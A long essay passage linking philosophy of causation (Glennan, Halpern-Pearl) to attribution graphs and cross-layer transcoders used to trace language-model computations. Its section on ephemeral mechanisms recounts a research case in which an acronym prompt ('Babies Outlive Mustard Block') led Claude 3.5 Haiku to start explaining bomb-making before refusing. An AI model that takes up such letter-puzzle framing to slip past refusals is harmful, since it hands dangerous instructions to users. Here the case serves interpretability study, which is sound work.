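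where C is the cause, E is the effect and each Bᵢ is a combination of background factors such as diet and exercise. A factor that raises the probability from 0.25 to 0.75 scores 0.5, and one that raises it from 0.001 to 0.003 scores only 0.002. To apply this to Harry, one should use the figures for people who share everything one knows about him. The rule points the wrong way for the squirrel, whose kick has a negative m, but anyone who watched the ball has better evidence than the statistics.

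### Producing an effect and making a difference to it

To say that one event caused another can mean that it helped bring the other about, or that it made a difference to whether the other occurred. Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation*, calls these production and dependence, while Glennan calls them productivity and relevance.

A firing squad shows that production can occur without relevance. One soldier's bullet fatally wounds the prisoner, but each of the other soldiers' shots is also enough to kill him, so he would have died even if that soldier had missed. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

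Conversely, an omission can be relevant to an effect without producing it. If a driver fails to brake and runs into the car in front, the failure is relevant because braking would have prevented the collision. But a failure to act is not an event, and it did not push the car forward. The collision was produced by the car's momentum, which the driver had produced by pressing the accelerator.

Some philosophers conclude that omissions are not causes. This view has awkward results in cases like the Stanford Encyclopedia's catapult example, in which Pam releases the catch and the catapult hurls a rock through a window. Releasing the catch doesn't push the rock; it only removes something that was preventing the launch. Yet most people would say that Pam caused the window to break.

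It is tempting to match production with singular claims and relevance with general ones, as Sober's two concepts do. Glennan agrees that they pair up naturally, but the failure to brake is a counterexample, since it made a difference on one particular occasion. Hitchcock rejects the match too. General claims can also be about production, so all four combinations are possible:

| | Production | Relevance |
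|---|---|---|
| **Singular** | This soldier's bullet made the wound that killed the prisoner. | If this driver had braked, the cars would not have collided. |
| **General** | Bullets kill people by wounding them. | Failing to brake makes collisions more likely. |

Keeping the two distinctions apart matters when someone tests a singular claim by removing the supposed cause. If the prisoner dies anyway, the shot was not relevant to his death, but it may still have produced it. (Features in a network can overdetermine an output in a similar way.)

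Federica Russo and Jon Williamson use autopsies to argue that doctors need evidence of both mechanisms and difference-making. To show that a heart attack killed a patient, Alf, a doctor needs to know of a mechanism by which heart attacks kill, and also that this attack made a difference. They think this is a problem for theories that build causation out of single mechanisms. Glennan accepts the point about evidence but disagrees that it is a problem. On his view, a known mechanism makes the heart attack a candidate, and the doctor must still rule out that Alf was dying of sepsis anyway. This is a little too quick, because even if Alf was dying of sepsis, the heart attack might still have produced his death. Glennan does add that there is probably no objective answer to what "the" cause of a death is.

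### Mechanisms as particulars

"If this driver had braked, the cars would not have collided" is a singular claim, but it seems to be true because of how brakes work in general. If so, singular relevance depends on general facts, as the generalist claims.

Glennan argues against this step. He holds that two events are causally connected when a mechanism connects them, and that mechanisms are particulars, each with its own place and time. On his view, the brakes of that particular car make the claim about the driver true.

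His definition of a mechanism and his conditions for ephemeral mechanisms both mention generalizations about how the parts interact, but he thinks these generalizations describe the interactions without governing them. For instance, the generalization that caffeine reliably makes him more active sums up what his metabolism does each time he drinks coffee. It holds for other people to the extent that their bodies work like his. Similarly, butter has no single melting point, because each sample has its own mixture of fats. This also explains why such generalizations are approximate and have exceptions.

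The argument works as long as a further mechanism underlies each interaction. Glennan's example is a toilet, in which the handle pulls a chain and the chain opens a valve. The chain is also a mechanism, with links as its parts. But the series has to end in fundamental interactions that have no mechanism beneath them, and the original question of what makes an interaction causal remains open for those.

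A follower of Hume would say that each individual case is just an instance of a pattern, and that laws summarize the pattern without explaining it. Glennan finds this hard to reconcile with the belief that we can change things by intervening on them. He quotes Stephen Mumford, who calls such views "irrefutable, but neither compelling, appealing nor intuitive".

Another possibility is that laws are real and govern the interactions. This would explain why satellites keep to elliptical orbits, which might otherwise look like an enormous coincidence. It would also make every singular causal claim, at every level, depend on general laws. Glennan prefers the view that each body acts on the other at each instant, and that the laws are true because there are many such cases. He thinks causes could determine their effects even in a world with no regularity.

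He does not claim to have proved this. All of these answers fit everything we observe, and the point about butter doesn't carry over to basic properties such as mass and charge. He also has no solution to the problems that quantum mechanics raises for his picture of parts that act locally. He concludes that the mechanistic approach is consistent with singularism and fits most naturally with it. That is a reasonable estimate, but singularism has a serious drawback, since it leaves the regularity of fundamental interactions unexplained.

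The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics have also called Glennan's account of causation circular, because the idea of a mechanism already includes causal interaction. Glennan concedes that he cannot reduce causation to anything else, but argues that theories based on interventions cannot either.

This disagreement matters less for things far above the level of fundamental physics. Even someone who believes in governing laws can agree that a generalization about butter holds only to the extent that samples of butter are alike. To extend a singular claim to new cases, one has to show that they resemble the original case in the relevant ways.

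### Equations and occasions

One can also write causal relations as equations without taking a position on their metaphysics. A structural causal model consists of variables and equations, each of which gives the value of one variable in terms of others. Variables without an equation, called exogenous, get their values from outside the model. The equations run in one direction, so "D := C" means that C determines D, not the reverse. To model an intervention, one replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Glennan regards such a model as a representation of a mechanism.

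Suppose that two soldiers shoot at a prisoner and either bullet would kill him. Let A be 1 if the first soldier fires and 0 if he does not, let B do the same for the second soldier, and let D be 1 if the prisoner dies. U₁ and U₂ stand for whatever leads each soldier to fire or not:

A := U₁
B := U₂
D := max(A, B)

These equations cover all four combinations of firing and not firing. Deciding what caused a particular death also requires the values of the variables on that occasion. If only the first soldier fired, setting A to 0 would change D to 0, so his shot caused the death. If both fired, setting A or B alone to 0 would leave D at 1, so neither shot was a cause by this test, which lawyers call the but-for test.

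The equations are general because they cover occasions that never happened, but they aren't general in quite the way that "smoking causes cancer" is. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the same formalism can represent one particular system or a type of system, and that theories of singular causes nearly always use it to represent a particular one. A singularist can therefore accept the equations as a description of what these two soldiers' shots would do.

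In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl use structural equations to define an actual, or singular, cause. Informally, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if both happened and the outcome depends on the event once we hold certain other things fixed. The cause must also contain nothing superfluous. If dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, the combination of dropping it and sneezing does not count as a cause.

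The definition has several versions, which differ in what we may hold fixed. The early ones let us suppose that the second soldier did not fire. The death then depends on the first soldier's shot, so each shot counts as a cause. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, allows us to hold variables only at the values they actually had. On this version, X = x is a cause of an outcome φ on occasion u in model M only if there are other variables W, with actual values w, and an alternative value x′ such that

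(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.

That is, φ would have been false on that occasion if someone had set X to x′ and held W at w. When both soldiers fire, only changing both shots would save the prisoner. The two shots together are therefore the cause, and each shot is "part of a cause".

The revised rule also handles cases in which one cause gets in ahead of another. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If the model has variables only for the throws and the shattering, its equation has the same form as the one for the soldiers and doesn't distinguish Suzy from Billy. Halpern therefore adds a variable for whether each rock hits the intact bottle:

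Suzy hits := Suzy throws
Billy hits := Billy throws and Suzy does not hit
Bottle shatters := Suzy hits or Billy hits

If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw was a cause. No similar choice of what to hold fixed shows that Billy's throw was a cause.

So a verdict about a singular cause depends on the choice of variables as well as on what happened. Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, study this with a switch that sends current through one of two circuits, either of which turns on a light:

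Circuit 1 := switch
Circuit 2 := not switch
Light := circuit 1 or circuit 2

The light comes on whichever way someone sets the switch, so the setting does not seem to be a cause. Under Halpern's rule it is one, because the light depends on the switch if we hold the unused circuit off. Lee and Bareinboim avoid this result by letting us hold fixed only variables that the supposed cause does not affect. To capture production, they also require a path from cause to effect on which every intermediate step is itself a cause. Their definition gives the expected verdicts on the switch and on two causes that are each sufficient, but it does so for the rocks only if the model includes the hits. A simpler model, in which a backup acts whenever the main cause fails, reduces to the same equations as the switch, so no definition based only on the equations and values can tell the two cases apart.

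A language model's computation already has the form of a structural causal model. Each neuron's formula works as a structural equation with the same weights on every prompt, and the prompt supplies the exogenous values. Researchers can also carry out interventions on the neurons. But they usually describe the computation in terms of features rather than neurons, and the choice of variables may change their conclusions about what caused an output.

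## How a local replacement model is built for one prompt

In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues published the method behind the traces of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They developed it largely on a smaller research model with 18 layers. In their example, the small model completes an acronym, continuing the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". To trace this output, they replace the model's neurons with features, then correct the substitute so that it matches the original model on this prompt. They train the features once for all prompts but have to work out new corrections for each one.

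### Training the features

Suppose one feature responds to the word "Digital" and a later feature makes the model more likely to write a "D". Measuring how much the first contributes to the second requires following its influence through the MLP layers in between. This is hard because MLP neurons are nonlinear. How strongly a neuron reacts to one input depends on its other inputs, so its output doesn't divide neatly into a share for each.

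Researchers train a transcoder to predict an MLP layer's output from its input using features, only a few of which are active at a time. When transcoders replace the MLP layers, one feature can act on another without any of the original neurons in between. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced this way of tracing circuits.

Ameisen and colleagues extended it with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the activations of the features at that layer are

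a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ).

Each row of the encoder matrix E_ℓ belongs to one feature and gives the direction in the stream that the feature responds to. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above the feature's threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. The transcoder's prediction for the MLP output at layer ℓ adds up what the features at that layer and all earlier layers write to it:

ŷ_ℓ = D(1→ℓ) a₁ + D(2→ℓ) a₂ + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ.

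The D's are decoder matrices. A feature has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to.

Training adjusts the encoders and decoders of all layers together to make the following quantity small:

Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_i tanh(c ‖d_i‖ a_i).

The first sum measures how far the predictions are from the true MLP outputs y_ℓ. The second sum runs over all features, where a_i is a feature's activation and ‖d_i‖ is the length of its concatenated decoder vectors. Because tanh levels off at 1, this sum is roughly a count of the active features. λ sets how much accuracy to trade for fewer active features, and c sets how quickly tanh levels off.

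The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, an average of 88 active features per text token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average of 235 active features per text token and an error of 21.7 percent. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder for an open model with 9 billion parameters would take about 3,800 hours on a single H100, a processor common in AI data centers.

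The main benefit of writing to many layers is a simpler graph. Models often strengthen the same information in layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer.

### Replacing the MLP layers

A replacement model uses the trained features to stand in for the MLPs. At each layer, it computes the feature activations from the residual stream and replaces the MLP's output with the prediction ŷ_ℓ. It computes attention as usual. This model accepts any prompt and does not yet include a correction for its errors.

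To test the replacement model, Ameisen and colleagues took short passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and compared its most likely next token with the original model's. They used only cases where the original was right but less than 80 percent confident, which removed the easiest predictions. For the 18-layer model, the replacement with the largest transcoder matched the original in 50 percent of cases. The test is demanding because one bad error anywhere can change the answer. Errors also build up, because a mistake in one layer changes the stream that the next features read, giving them inputs unlike those they were trained on.

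Barez and colleagues still gave the figure of about 50 percent in their November 2026 review. Much higher figures come from easier tests. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 percent agreement for a replacement of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, on prompts for the memory tasks under study. Those prompts were not selected for uncertain predictions, so the figure doesn't show that replacement models have become twice as good.

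### Fixing one prompt

A substitute that gives a different answer half the time is not a safe guide to why the model wrote "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model in three steps:

1. They substitute the cross-layer transcoder for the MLP layers, as before.
2. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and normalization denominators, and use these recorded values in the substitute.
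3. At every position and layer, they add an error term equal to the true MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction.

An attention pattern specifies how much each position draws on each earlier one. Before a component reads the residual stream, the model divides the vector by a measure of its overall size, called the normalization denominator, to keep the numbers manageable. Both the attention patterns and the denominators normally depend nonlinearly on the whole stream. Freezing them makes them constants for this prompt.

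Every activation in the local replacement model then matches the original. Both models start with the same text tokens and use the same attention pattern in the first layer, so the first features receive the same residual stream. If one component of the true MLP output is 5 and the transcoder predicts 4.2, the error term adds the missing 0.8. The next layer therefore also receives the same residual stream, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer up to the output.

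The match would be exact however bad the transcoder was, because the error terms absorb whatever it misses, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains. With no features at all, the error terms would equal the MLP outputs. The error terms are also specific to the input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes, so the replacement model will generally stop matching the original if someone changes "Digital" to "Global" and keeps the old error terms.

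### From features to edges

The attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model. Its nodes are the text tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the likely outputs, such as "DAG". A feature that is active at two positions gets two nodes. An edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t),

where a_s is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection on this prompt. To compute w, one adds up every route by which the source's output can reach the target without going through another feature:

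w(s→t) = Σ_ℓ d_s(ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ) e_t.

Here d_s(ℓ) is the vector that the source writes to layer ℓ, e_t is the target's encoder vector, and the sum runs from the source's layer to the layer just before the target's. The matrix J(ℓ) represents the routes between the source and the target. A vector passes along the residual stream unchanged. An attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) that carries the vector to another position multiplies it by a matrix that is the same for every prompt and by the amount of attention on this prompt. The frozen denominators rescale the result.

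The edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation, the number it has before JumpReLU applies the threshold:

h_t = Σ_s A(s→t).

This follows from the freezing. The stream that the target reads is the sum of everything earlier nodes wrote to it, and the encoder only multiplies and adds, so applying the encoder to the sum gives the same result as applying it to each contribution and then adding. Text tokens and error terms have no activation to multiply by, so their edges directly use the vectors they contribute.

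The sum gives the pre-activation, not the final activation, so an edge that contributes less than half of the total can still determine whether a feature activates. For example, if a feature has a threshold of 1 and a pre-activation of 1.5, removing an edge of 0.6 would lower the pre-activation to 0.9 and leave the feature inactive.

Two features at the same position can interact both directly and through attention, because a position can also attend to itself, as Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, point out. Suppose the direct weight is 0.3, the route through attention has strength 0.8, the amount of attention is 0.5 and the source's activation is 2. Leaving normalization aside, the edge is

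2 × (0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 1.4.

On another prompt, the source might be just as active while the attention is only 0.1. The edge is then

2 × (0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.76.

The edge has shrunk by almost half, although the features and the model's weights are the same. The direct route contributes 0.6 both times. Its weight of 0.3 is a virtual weight, which is fixed for all prompts. (Ameisen and colleagues sometimes use that term for the whole of w, which varies between prompts.) Features at different positions have no direct route between them, so the whole edge depends on attention.

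### Pruning the graph, and what remains for "DAG"

Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges. To reduce it, Ameisen and colleagues estimate how much each node influences the output along all paths, including indirect ones. They ignore the signs of the edges and rescale them so that the edges into each node sum to 1. If the table of these rescaled edges is the matrix M, the total influence of every node on every other is

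B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. M contains the direct effects, M² the effects through one intermediate node, and so on. For example, if a "Digital" feature supplies half of the input to a "say D" feature, and that feature supplies 0.4 of the input to the output, then this path contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

They rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep those that together account for about 80 percent of it. Then they prune the edges in a similar way, keeping about 98 percent of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. They call the thresholds arbitrary, and the choice greatly affects what a reader sees. For another acronym prompt, the default threshold left 55 nodes, while a stricter cut left 27 and a looser one 236. After pruning, the visible edges into a feature no longer add up exactly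 to its pre-activation.

For the DAG prompt, the pruned graph has three main paths, which start from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each of these words promote features for saying its first letter in the right place in the acronym, which in turn promote a set of "say DAG" features and the output itself. Other features register that the text is in the middle of an acronym. "National" has very little influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects the attention patterns, which the graph takes as given and does not explain.

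The three-path picture also depends on grouping features by hand. Three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or with different capitalization. Those differences don't matter for the acronym, which uses only the initial D, so the researchers treat the three as one unit. They tried to automate such groupings, but no method covered all the cases they needed. How finely to group features is a choice, and someone explaining how the model handles capital letters would presumably group these three differently.

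### What is fixed and what comes from the prompt

The graph combines general and particular ingredients. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* had already shown that circuits built from transcoders separate into terms that depend on the input and terms that do not. For the local replacement model, the division is as follows:

| Part | Same for every prompt | Taken from this prompt |
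|---|---|---|
| Features | Encoder and decoder vectors, thresholds | Which features are active, and how strongly |
| Direct connections | Virtual weights | Normalization denominators |
| Connections through attention | What each attention head does to the information it moves | Attention patterns, normalization denominators |
| Error terms | Nothing | The whole term |

An edge in the graph is therefore specific to the prompt, even when both of its features also appear in many other prompts. Averaging the direct connections over many prompts gives a more general picture, but this is an additional step.

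The error terms are the least general part of the local replacement model. They are also constants. If someone suppressed the "Digital" features in the original model, the part of the MLP output that the transcoder missed would probably change too, but in the local replacement model it stays the same. Error terms therefore have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and a path traced backward ends when it reaches one.

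Error terms sometimes hide nearly everything of interest. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling, and it refused. Although the local replacement model matched Haiku exactly, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces all the way back to the prompt's text tokens. The completeness score is more lenient, giving partial credit for each important node whose inputs come from features or text tokens. On a prompt from a patent document, which the 18-layer model completed with "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness. Separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.37 and 0.78.

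### Why an exact match is not enough

Ameisen and colleagues warn that the local replacement model may reach the same activations as the original model by different mechanisms. They compare it to a Taylor approximation, which replaces a complicated function with a simpler one that agrees with it at a chosen point and stays close nearby. For example, the line 6x − 9 approximates x² around x = 3. Both give 9 at x = 3. At 3.1, x² gives 9.61 and the line gives 9.6, but at 5 they give 25 and 21. The match at 3 doesn't show that both values are computed the same way, since computing 6x − 9 doesn't involve squaring x.

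The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is. A Taylor approximation has the right slope as well as the right value, while the error terms guarantee only the value. Adding them is like moving a line up or down until it passes through a point. The line 2x + 3 also gives 9 at x = 3, but it is noticeably off at 3.1, where it gives 9.2. Similarly, in structural causal models, two sets of equations can assign the same value to every variable on one occasion and still predict different effects for any intervention.

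In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) shows how a transcoder can learn the wrong mechanism. His original network makes each number in a list positive, treating every number separately. He trains a transcoder on the network's inputs and outputs but repeats one list, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), many times. The transcoder develops a feature that detects this list and produces the whole answer at once. The penalty on active features encourages this, since one memorized answer needs fewer features than three separate calculations. The transcoder's output is right for that list, but a slight change to only the first number could shift the transcoder's first three outputs, whereas in the original only the first would shift. Olah removed the problem by also training the transcoder to match how the original's outputs respond to small changes in the input. He presents this as a preliminary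 result in a toy setting.

Cross-layer transcoders can also hide steps in a model's computation, because of the same property that makes their graphs simple. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, shows this with a hand-built two-layer network that has four inputs. The network checks whether exactly one of the first two inputs is true and exactly one of the last two is true. Its first layer works on each pair, and its second combines the results. With enough pressure toward sparsity, the cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without ever using a second-layer feature. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly.

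According to a longer write-up of the same work, this happens because an active feature adds little to the training penalty by also writing to later layers, while activating another feature there adds a lot. Training therefore favors shortcuts that skip intermediate steps. In this example, the two mechanisms agree on every valid input, so no prompt would reveal the mistake and one has to intervene on the network. Cutting the connection between the two layers breaks the original network, but a graph from the transcoder would suggest that the connection did not matter.

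Real language models are harder to judge because nobody knows the true mechanism in advance. In Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, graphs from a cross-layer transcoder attributed nearly all of the output to features in the first two layers, while graphs from per-layer transcoders spread it evenly across the layers. This is indirect evidence that the shortcuts also occur in practice. Ameisen and colleagues recognized the risk in 2025. Their per-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, but the cross-layer graph did not.

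### Testing the graph by perturbing the model

An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and Ameisen and colleagues test it by changing features in the original while it runs. For the DAG prompt, they set each group of features in turn to the negative of its normal value. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial. The features for saying "DA" weakened when they suppressed either "Digital" or "Analytics", as the graph predicts.

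Part of this agreement is automatic. The researchers keep the attention patterns frozen during these experiments, and an edge in the graph is the effect of one feature's output on another feature through fixed connections. If the graph has X acting on Y and Y on Z, suppressing X is almost bound to weaken Y, so the more informative result is whether Z also changes. The tests are also coarse. The researchers usually change whole groups of features, look at the direction of the effect and choose the range of layers where it is largest. Sometimes they need a large change to see much effect. The group for the "A" in the middle of the acronym, which contains only one feature, had little effect until they set it to minus five times its normal value.

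They also ran broader tests that did not depend on picking out an interesting path. In one, they switched off every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, recorded how much the later features changed, and compared these changes with the influence that the graph assigned to each pair of features. The Spearman correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked the pairs in the right order and 0 that its ranking was unrelated to the real effects. So the graph is a fairly good guide to which features affect which others. The test does not check whether the graph has the sign of each effect right, because influence scores ignore signs.

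Another test compares the two models as wholes. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change at one position in the original model and the local replacement model, for example by altering an earlier feature, and measured how activity changed in later layers. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means that they point in the same direction and 0 that they are unrelated. The normalized error was about 0.4, so the match was already far from exact. The discrepancies compounded over further layers, and were worse for the size of the changes than for their direction. Ameisen and colleagues think the frozen normalization denominators may be the reason, since in the original model they would adjust to the change. Larger transcoders were, if anything, slightly less faithful on this test, even though they reconstruct activations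 better.

Both models had frozen attention in this test, so the figures leave out any effect a change has on where the model attends. Agreement would probably be lower with normal attention. The results support claims about short stretches of a graph much better than claims about a long chain from the prompt to the answer. The results date from 2025, and the comparison of whole models used the 18-layer research model.

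### What has changed since 2025

Most later work keeps the construction and changes one part of it. With open software such as *circuit-tracer*, people can use the method on models that anyone can download. Several groups have re-implemented the method, according to an overview on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

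*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the graph to explain the score of a probe instead of the next token. A probe is a simple test for whether the model's activity represents some concept, so the graph shows which features made that concept detectable on the prompt.

Others have applied the method beyond text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a version of Gemma 3 that accepts images, with a transcoder for each layer. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to the image generator FLUX.1. When its researchers replaced all 32 MLPs they studied without correcting the errors, the images kept their overall composition but differed in textures and small objects. This suggests what error terms may contain, though a language model's errors may not be as minor.

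Kamath and colleagues extended the graphs to explain attention patterns. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead retrains the model to use less attention. Accounting for 90 percent of an edge took on average 3.4 times fewer attention heads in the retrained GPT-2 than in the ordinary one. The graph is simpler, but it describes the retrained model rather than the original. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (2026), Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues trace single inputs without training a replacement model.

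The features have improved in some respects. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the penalty on active features with a fixed total of 360 per text token, which training distributes over the 36 layers of the open model Qwen3-8B. The resulting transcoder left 27 percent of the variation in MLP outputs unexplained, compared with 32 percent for one with JumpReLU and a penalty, which used 452 features. It also scored higher on replacement and completeness. But these scores measure how much the features cover, and a transcoder that takes shortcuts could do well on them. Zhuo and colleagues found that the early layers received more features than their difficulty would suggest, and that early features partly reconstructed the output of the last layers. This is compatible with the skipped steps in the four-input network.

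The most serious challenge concerns the choice of features over neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons in each layer and added a small trained correction. The result predicted the original model's outputs better than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. In 13 open transcoders, many features were close copies of single neurons, and these copies accounted for around half or more of all feature activity in the later layers. They were also the features that matched how the MLP responds to small changes and reappeared when researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start.

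Transcoders still have advantages, since they picked out specific two-word phrases that hardly any single neuron responds to. Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared neurons with per-layer transcoders, so cross-layer ones may behave differently. But if a feature appears in one training run and not the next, two equally careful researchers could trace the same prompt in the same model and get graphs with different parts, even though both graphs would match the model's activations exactly.

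## What the trace of a single prompt explains

A trace is accurate if the features in it were active in the original model and affected one another as the graph shows. An accurate trace might explain a single event, like a historian's account of a battle, or it might describe a mechanism that the model uses regularly. Glennan's three conditions for an ephemeral mechanism help to distinguish these possibilities. He proposed them for human and natural history, but they don't exclude computations.

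### Reliable parts, arranged by the prompt

The parts of an ephemeral mechanism have to interact reliably, so that changing one part predictably changes another. An edge in an attribution graph fits this description because changing the source feature proportionally changes its contribution to the target. In the original model, unlike in the local replacement model, this proportionality holds only approximately and only near the prompt.

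That seems to be enough, since Glennan allows generalizations that break down, and even ones that apply to a single individual, such as McClellan's caution. A generalization about one model near one prompt is narrower still, but it can support claims about what would have happened on that prompt.

The Dallas prompt gives an example of reliable interaction. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, but the features for saying the name of a capital hardly changed. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for saying the name of a capital and hardly changed the "Texas" features. The interactions had limits. When the researchers replaced Texas with a place that is not a U.S. state, they sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly before the answer changed.

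The second condition, that chance or outside factors may have brought the parts together, is easy to meet, because the prompt comes from outside the model and determines which features become active and where attention goes. Nothing in their separate histories had prepared Barthes and the truck to meet, but the features in a trace belong to one network, and training shaped their connections to predict text. The link between "Texas" and "Austin" is therefore more like a guillotine than a laundry truck, since it probably exists because it regularly produces this kind of result.

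An odd prompt can still combine such links in a way that training did not prepare the model for. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to put together the first letters of the words in "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and immediately explain how to make one. The model wrote "BOMB", began to answer, and then broke off with a sentence starting "However". In the traces, separate groups of features each contributed letters, and nothing combined them into the idea of a bomb before the model wrote the word. Features for harmful requests then responded to the model's own phrase "To make a bomb", and features for the start of a new sentence helped produce the "However".

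The parts of this mechanism are familiar. The small research model builds "DAG" from separate letters in much the same way, and Haiku refuses when someone asks directly how to make a bomb. The timing went wrong here because the model had started to answer before its features for harmful requests became active. This is a good candidate for an ephemeral mechanism, with reliable links in an unusual arrangement.

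### Running the same prompt again

The third condition is harder to apply. It requires a configuration that is short-lived and does not belong to a type with many instances. Activations last only as long as the run, but the weights remain, and anyone with access to the model can enter the same prompt tomorrow and get the same computation, apart from small rounding differences. Nobody could repeat Barthes's walk home from lunch in this way, so it may seem strange to call the model's mechanism ephemeral.

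Repeating a process under identical conditions shows very little about it. A marble dropped on an upturned bowl would end up in the same place every time if one could reproduce the drop exactly. Glennan mentions Stephen Jay Gould's suggestion that if we could "rewind the tape" of life, very different animals would have evolved. Gould's point was about small variations in the circumstances, so an exact replay would not test it. The corresponding test for a language model is to change the prompt slightly and see whether the same arrangement of parts still produces the output.

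That the weights are permanent doesn't settle the matter either. The truck and the pedestrian both existed before they met, and both had lasting properties that explain what happened. The weights likewise give features lasting dispositions to affect one another. Only the configuration has to be short-lived, which here means which features are active, where in the text they are active and how strongly.

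A better argument against ephemerality is that the configuration may recur on other prompts. For instance, Lindsey and colleagues obtained analogous graphs for the Oakland and Dallas prompts. The two mechanisms differ in their particular features, but they are instances of one type when described as a step from a city to its state and then from the state to its capital. We choose how coarsely to describe them, but whether the coarser description fits both prompts depends on the model. The model could instead have memorized that Austin goes with Dallas, and Lindsey and colleagues did find such a shortcut operating alongside the two-step route.

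Other patterns recur less reliably. On one prompt for a rhyming couplet, Haiku activated features for "rabbit" before it began the line that ended with that word. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. They can't tell whether the model sometimes writes without a plan or whether their transcoder lacks some of the features.

So whether a trace describes an ephemeral mechanism depends on whether other prompts share its pattern, which the trace alone cannot show. Similarly, a perfect film of the collision in Paris would not show how often laundry trucks kill pedestrians.

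### Four things a trace might explain

Someone might want the trace to explain this run, any run of this prompt, runs of similar prompts, or the behavior as a whole.

Explaining a prompt differs from explaining one run of it because a language model doesn't directly choose a word. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish the model, which assigns a probability to each possible next text token, from the larger system that uses these probabilities to produce text. They hold that mechanistic interpretability explains why the model assigns the probabilities it does. Ameisen and colleagues gave their research model the text "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and it assigned "basketball" a probability of 65 percent. A trace can explain that probability, but if the system picks its next word at random according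 to the probabilities, the trace cannot explain why this run produced "basketball" when another run might not.

By Glennan's demanding standard, a narrative explains an outcome only to the extent that it shows the outcome was necessary. The trace therefore explains the word only in part, unless the system always picks the most likely text token. More is left unexplained in long answers, because each word the system picks becomes part of the input for the next. A full explanation of a paragraph would be a series of traces with a random draw after each one, which looks much more like a historical narrative than any single trace does.

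The prompt's text and the model's weights determine the computation up to the random draw. One accurate trace therefore explains every run of the same prompt, without further evidence about the model.

Extending the explanation of a single prompt to similar prompts requires evidence, and someone first has to specify which prompts count as similar. Changes that look trivial to a person may matter to a model. For example, the 18-layer research model is much better at "36+59=" when "calc:" comes first, while Haiku does not need the prefix.

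An explanation of the behavior has to cover the whole range of prompts, including those on which the model fails or uses a different mechanism. Finding a circuit that reproduces the behavior is not enough. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found experimentally that several circuits could replicate the same behavior, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations.

| What the trace should explain | Example | Evidence needed |
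|---|---|---|
| This run | Why the model wrote "basketball" just now | An accurate trace, tested with interventions, and how the system picked the word |
| Any run of this prompt | Why "basketball" had a probability of 65 percent | An accurate trace, tested with interventions |
| Runs of similar prompts | Why the model names the right sport for other famous athletes | A stated range of prompts, with traces or interventions for a sample of them |
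| The behavior | How the model recalls facts about people | Evidence from the whole range, including errors and alternative routes |

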